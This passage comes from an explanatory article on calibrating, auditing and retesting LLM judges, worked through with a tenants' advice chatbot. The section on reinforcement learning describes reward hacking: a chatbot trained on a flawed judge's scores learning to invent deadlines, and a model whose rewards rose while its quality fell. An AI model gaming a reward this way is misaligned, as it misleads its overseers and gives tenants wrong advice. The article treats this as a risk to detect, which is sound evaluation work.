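| First new task | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Second new task | 75% | 25% | 50% |

The accuracy gap is zero for both new tasks. The scores are perfectly calibrated on the first and off by 50 points on the second.

Collecting more unlabelled answers doesn't help. Suppose the judge can't tell the answers to a new task apart and gives them all the same score. The share of correct answers could be 25% in one case and 75% in another. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any calibration method must return the same probability q. Its error is |q − 0.25| in the first case and |q − 0.75| in the second. These errors add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them must be 0.25 or more. Without labels or a further assumption, no method can therefore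 guarantee an error below 25 percentage points.

One such assumption is that an answer with given features is equally likely to be correct in both tasks, and only the mix of answers differs. A user can then give more weight to the labelled answers that resemble the new ones. This worked on artificial data that Afrin and Shihab built to fit the assumption. On real tasks, the wording of the questions differed so much that a simple classifier could typically tell the two tasks apart perfectly. Almost no labelled answers resembled the new ones, so weighting them did not change the results.

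### Sixteen labels from the new task

For their main experiment, Afrin and Shihab used eight domains, including maths, reading comprehension, summaries and code, with 40 questions each. A small Qwen model answered the questions, and each judge gave a probability that the answer was correct. They calibrated each judge on one domain and tested it on another, for every ordered pair of domains, which gives 56 transfers per judge. That made 448 transfers for eight small open judges, 224 for four somewhat larger ones, and 56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They repeated the first 448 with answers from a small Llama model, for a total of 1,176 transfers with 13 judges.

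The table covers the first 448. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so a negative change is an improvement over the raw scores.

| Method | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the source domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from the source domain | −0.052 | 34% |
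| Temperature scaling | 168 from the seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab mainly compare temperature scaling fitted on 16 new labels, which made 9% of transfers worse, with Platt scaling fitted on the source domain, which made 34% worse. On the Llama model's answers, the figures were 5% and 24%. This comparison changes both the labels and the formula. With the formula held fixed, switching to new labels cut the share made worse from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling, a drop that could easily be chance.

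The 9% is also based on less evidence than 448 separate transfers would provide. A calibration fitted on the new domain doesn't depend on the source domain, so there are only 64 distinct combinations of judge and domain, and six of them got worse.

The small judges were also so poor that almost any method that moved their scores toward 0.5 would have helped. Their raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every answer a probability of 0.5. Temperature scaling with new labels lowered the average to about 0.243, barely better than 0.25.

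New labels have a clearer advantage with the better judges, whose results are more relevant to current users. For the four larger open judges, Platt scaling fitted on the source domain made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average. Fitting on 16 new labels instead lowered the score by 0.052 and made none of the eight domains worse.

The accuracy gap poorly predicted whether a transferred Platt calibration would help or harm. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25 on the Qwen model's answers and 0.09 on the Llama model's, and neither was clearly different from zero. Afrin and Shihab also derived a test that uses labels from both tasks to prove that a calibration has failed. The test was valid but far too conservative, detecting only 13% of failures with 1,024 labels per task. Sixteen labels were more useful for fitting a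 new calibration than for running the test.

The models that wrote the answers in this experiment had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, all the tasks were in English, and each transfer was tested on only 24 of a domain's 40 questions. Programs supplied most of the labels, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied most of the labels for the summaries, which a model of the same family and size had written. The results are a good reason to label some outputs from a new task, but they don't establish that 16 labeled outputs are enough.

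### The transport audit

A user can also keep an old calibration and test it on each new system. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose the following procedure:

1. Collect judge scores and reference labels on outputs from one system.
2. Fit a function f that predicts the label from the score and, if useful, from other features such as the length of the output.
3. For each new system, collect reference labels on a small sample, typically 50 to 200 outputs.
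4. Calculate the residual for each output, which is its label minus the prediction from f, and test whether the average residual is zero.
5. If it isn't, recalibrate on the new system or don't publish its average score.

This is a transport audit. The average residual is the right thing to test because it equals the error in the new system's estimated average:

true average − average prediction = average of (label − prediction)

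Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. They calibrated on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, then audited four other systems: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version that deliberately gave unhelpful answers.

The first three systems passed. The unhelpful one failed because the calibrated judge overrated its answers by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan would therefore withhold its average score, though they report that the error didn't change its rank. Across all their tests, calibration that took answer length into account put 94% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 91% for raw scores. Calibration improved the error bars more. Nominal 95% intervals based on raw scores never contained the true average,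 while the best calibrated ones did about 95% of the time.

The reference labels came from GPT-5, so these results show how well a cheap model can predict the labels of a more expensive one. Both are OpenAI models, and the audit would not detect any error they share. The unhelpful system was also easy to catch. In a separate, harder test on code, GPT-4o mini judged its own programs against unit tests, and the average residual was −0.065, which was statistically significant.

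Calibration and the error-rate correction fail in different circumstances. On 9,999 pairs of answers, calibration was typically off by 0.4 points and the correction by 6.1, partly because the correction reduces each score to pass or fail. But calibration depends on how common good outputs were in the labelled data. When Landesberg and Narayan changed the share of positive labels in the calibration data from about half to 30% or 70%, calibration was off by 14 points, while the correction's bias stayed below 1 point.

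The tenants' service would have the same problem. In its 200 labelled answers, 82% of the passes and 31% of the fails were good, so a calibration would assign those probabilities to future passes and fails. If the chatbot improved until 90% of its answers were good and the judge's error rates held, the judge would pass 90.6% of them. Calibration would give:

0.906 × 82.5% + 0.094 × 31.0% ≈ 78%

The correction would give the right answer, 90%.

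### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose the service audits the new version that the judge passes 89% of the time. The old calibration predicts a pass rate of 0.89 × 82.5% + 0.11 × 31.0%, or about 77%. If the true rate is 64%, the average residual is −12.5 points. The residuals have a standard deviation of about 47 points, so the chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% significance level depends heavily on the sample size:

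| Answers labelled | Standard error | Chance of detecting the shift |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 6.7 points | 47% |
| 100 | 4.7 points | 75% |
| 200 | 3.3 points | 96% |

With 50 labels, the low end of the recommended range, the audit would miss a fall this large more often than not. A pass means only that the sample didn't reveal a problem. The service could be stricter and accept the calibration only if the whole 95% interval for the average residual lies within 5 points of zero. That would take about 340 labels even if the observed average were exactly zero.

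The caseworkers could also use the audit labels to estimate the new pass rate directly. With 100 labels, the standard error would be 4.8 percentage points without the judge and 4.7 with it, so this judge barely improves the estimate. A better judge would leave smaller residuals, so the caseworkers would need fewer labels for the same precision.

If the audit fails, the service can add the average residual to the calibrated estimate. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to recalibrate or withhold the estimate, because this adjustment corrects only the average. Ameur and colleagues apply the adjustment by default, without waiting for a failed audit. Their approach suits a service that needs only its overall pass rate, provided the service labels a random sample and reports the uncertainty.

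### Errors that a passed audit can hide

An average residual of zero can conceal large errors that cancel out. Suppose half the tenants ask about evictions and half about repairs:

| Topic | Calibrated estimate | True pass rate | Average residual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evictions | 80% | 65% | −15 points |
| Repairs | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| Overall | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The calibration passes the audit, but it doesn't show that more than a third of the answers about evictions are bad. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the average residual within bands of the judge's score, which can reveal some of these errors. The service should also check important topics separately. With 100 labels split evenly between the two topics, each topic's average would have a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the service would need more labels to see the problem clearly.

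A pass also applies only to the chatbot and the period the sample came from. A change in the law could make previously correct answers wrong, so the service should repeat the audit after any such change and after each new release.

Checking more often also creates a statistical problem. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if it is calculated once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Ameur and colleagues simulated recalculating the interval after every new record, up to 3,000 records, and it contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. They offer a wider interval that remains valid under constant checking, and it contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of runs. The service can avoid the problem more simply by deciding how many answers to label before it looks at any of them.

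## Testing the judge on the decision it will serve

An audit of the average can show that a judge gives the right overall pass rate, but the tenants' service may also want the judge to choose which of four drafts to send. A judge can do one of these jobs well and the other badly, because different errors matter for each.

| Use | Error that matters most | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Favouring one system, or missing small differences | Compare the judge's ranking with people's on systems of similar quality |
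| Choosing the best of several outputs | Ties and wrong orderings among answers to one question | Have people score every candidate for a sample of questions |
| Accepting or rejecting single outputs | Passing bad outputs | Measure the true negative rate and the share of passes that are bad |
| Rewarding a model in training | Giving high scores to faults the model can learn to produce | Have people grade outputs at several points during training |

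### Ranking systems of similar quality

Researchers often validate a judge by showing that it ranks chatbots in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) point out that those chatbots usually differ a lot in quality, while developers mostly compare versions of one model. Xu and colleagues recalculated the agreement for eight automatic evaluators, using only pairs of systems that the evaluator scored similarly. The table gives Kendall's tau for four of the evaluators.

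| Evaluator | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 | Less than 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.555 | 0.076 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.869 means that the two rankings agree on 93% of pairs, and a tau of 0.196 means that they agree on 60%. Two points is about the size of the improvements that recent papers report on these evaluators. (The paper's text puts all eight evaluators above 0.7 on the full set of pairs, but its table gives AlpacaEval 1.0 only 0.583.)

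Some of this drop is unavoidable, because systems with nearly equal scores are hard to order and Chatbot Arena's own ranking of them is uncertain. But evaluators like AlpacaEval make ordering them harder by comparing every system with one fixed reference model. If the reference beats two systems almost every time, it is hard to tell from their win rates which is better. The same thing happens with human votes. When Xu and colleagues ranked chatbots by people's votes against a single reference, the correlation with the full Arena ranking was only 0.40 to 0.58.

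Averaging over three references seemed to help another evaluator, WildBench, which reached a tau of 0.455 for systems less than 2 points apart. However, the published scores include only 11 such pairs, so a tau of 0.455 means that WildBench ordered 8 correctly and 3 incorrectly.

The tenants' service can compare its two chatbot versions directly, but its judge shrinks the difference between them. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions:

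difference in judged pass rate = (TPR + TNR − 1) × true difference = 0.34 × true difference

A true gain of 5 points would appear as 1.7 points. With 2,000 answers from each version, the standard error of the judged difference is 1.1 points, so the service could easily miss the gain. An 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 7,000 answers from each version. If the judge's error rates differ between versions, even the direction of the judged difference may be wrong.

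A judge can also rank systems well, as the more accurate judges did in MobileJudgeBench, but still misjudge many individual outputs. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) therefore recommends measuring agreement on individual labels as well as on rankings.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers to one question and the judge picks one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores that came with the data. The main measure is recovery:

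recovery = (average quality of judge's choices − average quality of random choices) / (average quality of best answers − average quality of random choices)

GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all the answers, a level many developers would accept. But its recovery was only 21.0%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

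The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference). When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average score, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs that shared a prompt.

Easy comparisons can make a judge look more reliable than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67.2%, but GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four answers apart. A service should therefore test its judge on drafts its own chatbot would produce.

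Five other judges scored answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts. Recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, so the weakness is not universal. The dataset closely resembles the one in Landesberg and Narayan's transport audit, where GPT-5 supplied the labels, so the reference scores here may also come from a model.

Asking the judge to compare answers directly can break ties. On 7,000 pairs, this raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's recovery from single scores was far higher there than in the main study, so it's unclear which method is better for four drafts.

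The two invented judges from earlier, each 80.5% accurate, illustrate how the choice of judge affects the tenants' service. Suppose the chatbot writes four drafts, each with an independent 75% chance of being good. The service sends a random draft from those the judge passes, or any draft if the judge fails all four.

| Method of choosing | Chance that the tenant gets a good answer | Recovery |
|---|---:|---:|
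| Random draft | 75.0% | 0% |
| First judge (TPR 94%, TNR 40%) | 82.4% | 30% |
| Second judge (TPR 82%, TNR 76%) | 90.6% | 63% |
| Perfect judge | 99.6% | 100% |

The second judge is twice as useful for this purpose. Real drafts tend to share mistakes, which reduces the gain from using any judge. The caseworkers should therefore label all four drafts for a sample of questions and calculate the recovery directly.

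### From choosing answers to training on them

Benchmark accuracy can predict best-of-N results well if the benchmark involves the same kind of choice. RewardBench 2 mostly asks for the one correct answer among four to the same prompt. To see whether its scores predict later use, Malik and colleagues had an open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and had 113 reward models each pick one. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks. (The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.)

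The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of an existing version trained on preference data without a reward model.

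Those reward models matched the training set-up. Results were much worse when the reward model was built on a different model family from the model being trained, or had learned from different prompts. In these cases, some of the highest scorers on the benchmark hardly helped.

Part of the reason is probably that best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged, while reinforcement learning pushes it towards whatever the judge rewards. The model can end up writing answers unlike any used to test the judge. *R-Align* (2026) reports an example with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar benchmark accuracy. Rewards rose steadily during training with either judge, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original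 RewardBench were correlated with worse results after training.

Training the chatbot on the tenants' judge's scores could teach it to make up deadlines. In the planted-fault test, the judge passed wrong deadlines more than twice as often as missing ones, so the chatbot would earn more reward by inventing a deadline than by leaving it out. More accurate judges did produce better phone agents in MobileJudgeBench, but a judge that is accurate on the old chatbot's answers could still have this kind of flaw. The caseworkers would need to grade samples from several points in the training run, and the service should stop training if the judge's scores keep rising while the caseworkers' grades don't.

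### Which single verdicts to send to a person

If the judge screens answers before tenants see them, each individual verdict matters. Of the 171 answers that the original judge passes, 30 (17.5%) are bad. The service can't have a caseworker read everything, so it would help to know which passes are most likely to be wrong.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate this risk without human labels. Their method needs a panel of judges that choose between two options and report a probability for each. It works as follows:

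1. Record each judge's probabilities with the original prompt and, where possible, with variations such as swapped answers or a stricter rubric.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts each judge's probability on an item from the other judges' responses.
3. Measure how undecided the panel is, how far each judge's confidence departs from the prediction, and how much the probabilities change with the prompt.
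4. Convert the three measurements into percentiles z₁, z₂ and z₃ among other unlabelled items, and combine them:

risk = 1 − ((1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃))^(1/3)

For one item, the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which gives a risk of 0.79. Three of the five judges had voted for the wrong answer.

The table shows what would happen if people reviewed the riskier half of the verdicts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

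| Benchmark | Errors among all verdicts | Errors in the safer half | Share of all errors that fall in the safer half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 28% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 20% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 14% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 32% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 38% |

The method helps but leaves many errors in the safer half, which nobody reviews. On average, it gave a wrong verdict a higher risk than a right one 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best simpler measure, which uses only how undecided the panel's average probability is. The error rate in the safer half averaged 14.7% with the full method and 17.4% with the simpler measure. The figures for LLMBar and LLMEval² are rough because those tests used only 83 and 40 items per trial.

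A judge's confident mistakes are the hardest to find. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% probability to its verdict on 1,326 RewardBench items. Only 3.7% of those verdicts were wrong, but these mistakes made up 46% of its errors, so reviewing only the less confident verdicts would miss nearly half of them. A second judge may not catch them either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed with one another more than with the labels on all seven panels that had graded labels. Ba and colleagues found that their risk-scoring method still had some success when at least 80% of the panel agreed, but they warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

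For best-of-N choices, the gap between the top two scores is a poor guide to which cases would benefit from a better judge. Landesberg found a correlation of only 0.01 between this gap and the improvement from consulting one. Scoring each answer five times and measuring the spread gave a correlation of 0.26, as did asking the judge for a range instead of a single score.

With human labels, a user can also set a limit on the error rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses labelled items to choose an uncertainty threshold, so that the error rate among the verdicts the judge keeps is very likely to stay below a chosen level. When its uncertainty is too high, the judge searches the web, and if that doesn't help, it flags the case for human review. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones.

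The tenants' service could have caseworkers read the riskiest passes before tenants receive them. They should also read a small random sample of the rest, because otherwise the service couldn't tell how many confident mistakes it is sending out.

### What happens when the judge changes

A judge's test results apply only to the exact model, prompt and settings tested. Switching to a newer model is an obvious reason to retest, because people tend to assume that it will be better.

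Yang and colleagues tested that assumption on Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and on four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. They compared each judge with the next in its series on three datasets of paired answers, making 18 comparisons in all. After correction for the number of tests, only two showed a clear gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. On one dataset, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points between successive MiniMax releases. The tests could have missed small gains, but users can't assume that a larger or newer judge will be more accurate.

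A new version of a judge can be worse than the old one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the judge became harsher or more lenient in all five version changes it examined in essay scoring. Agreement with human scores rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell below the Sonnet 4 level with 4.6.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports the most extreme case. It compared how old and new versions of three open models scored machine learning research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score and replaced 59% of the proposals in version 3.1's top 30%. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone reading a few of them might have missed the problem. The model could still tell better code reviews from worse ones, so the fault depended on the task.

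Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If all the scores have moved up or down together, the user can recalibrate. If the order has changed, the user must rescore the old outputs with the new judge, because no formula can recover the new order from the old scores. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the user shouldn't adopt it for that task. They propose a check of about 200 calls to identify the change.

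Accuracy alone can miss an important change. Suppose the tenants' service tries a new judge on its 200 labelled answers:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good answers passed | 141 of 150 (94%) | 132 of 150 (88%) |
| Bad answers failed | 20 of 50 (40%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| Judged pass rate | 85.5% | 75.0% |

The pass rate drops by 10.5 points on the same answers because the judge has become better at catching bad ones. Anyone watching only the pass rate would think the chatbot had got worse.

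Because both judges graded the same answers, the service can use McNemar's test, as Yang and colleagues did. The test counts only the answers that one judge got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the new judge corrected 14 of the old judge's mistakes on the bad answers and made 2 new ones. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time (p = 0.004). On the good answers, suppose it corrected 2 mistakes and made 11 new ones (p = 0.02). Combining all 200 answers gives 16 corrections and 13 new mistakes (p = 0.71), which looks like no change. The service should therefore test good and bad answers separately.

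### When to test again

The judge needs a retest when the chatbot, the rubric or the users change, as well as when the judge itself is updated. A new chatbot can make mistakes that the judge has never been tested on. A revised rubric changes which verdicts count as right, so some old labels may no longer apply. New users may ask different questions or need something different from an answer, for example if the service starts advising students in shared housing.

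There is less direct evidence about new users than about new models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) studied individual people's preferences and found that three benchmarks poorly predicted how reward models would rank in best-of-N selection, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.26. A judge can also do well overall but grade one group badly. In Usami and colleagues' larger test, a judge met their standard on 485 pairs overall, but with a strict prompt it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 pairs about following precise instructions. The service should label a separate sample of the answers given to any new group of users.

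### A retest plan for the tenants' service

The service needs two tests because the judge and the chatbot can change independently. The first uses a fixed set, initially the 200 labelled answers. The service reruns this test whenever the judge changes, and once a month in case the company hosting the judge model has changed it without notice. The second test uses a fresh sample of labelled answers from each new version of the chatbot.

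| What changed | What the service does |
|---|---|
| Judge model, prompt, settings or software | Reruns the fixed set and compares each verdict with the old one |
| Chatbot | Has caseworkers label a fresh random sample, then runs the judge on it |
| Rubric | Has caseworkers label fresh answers with the new wording, then runs the judge |
| Kind of user | Has caseworkers label a sample from the new group, then runs the judge |
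| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Reruns the fixed set monthly |

The fixed set is good at detecting changes in the judge because its answers and labels stay the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this to determine whether a falling score comes from the product or the judge. In tests that replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. Monthly checks also avoid most of the false alarms that constant checking causes. Li found such alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Running the unchanged judge twice at the start would show how much its verdicts vary by chance.

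But the fixed set can't reveal new kinds of mistakes by the chatbot, because its answers came from the old version. If the judge caught only 20% of the next version's bad answers, it would still catch 20 of the 50 in the fixed set. The fresh sample would show the lower catch rate, and it can also serve as a transport audit of the old calibration.

The fresh sample would miss a silent change to the judge, because the service collects one only when the chatbot, rubric or users change. Even if a new sample followed such a change, its answers would differ from the earlier ones, so a different result could come from either a changed judge or answers that are harder to grade. Rerunning the fixed set takes only 200 judge calls and shows whether the judge has changed.

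If the chatbot and judge both need updating, the service should change one at a time, or run the old and new judges on answers from both the old and new chatbots. After each chatbot release, the fresh sample should become the next fixed set if it contains enough bad answers to measure the true negative rate. If the service uses the judge to choose among four drafts, the sample should include all four drafts for each question so caseworkers can also check whether the judge still picks the good ones.
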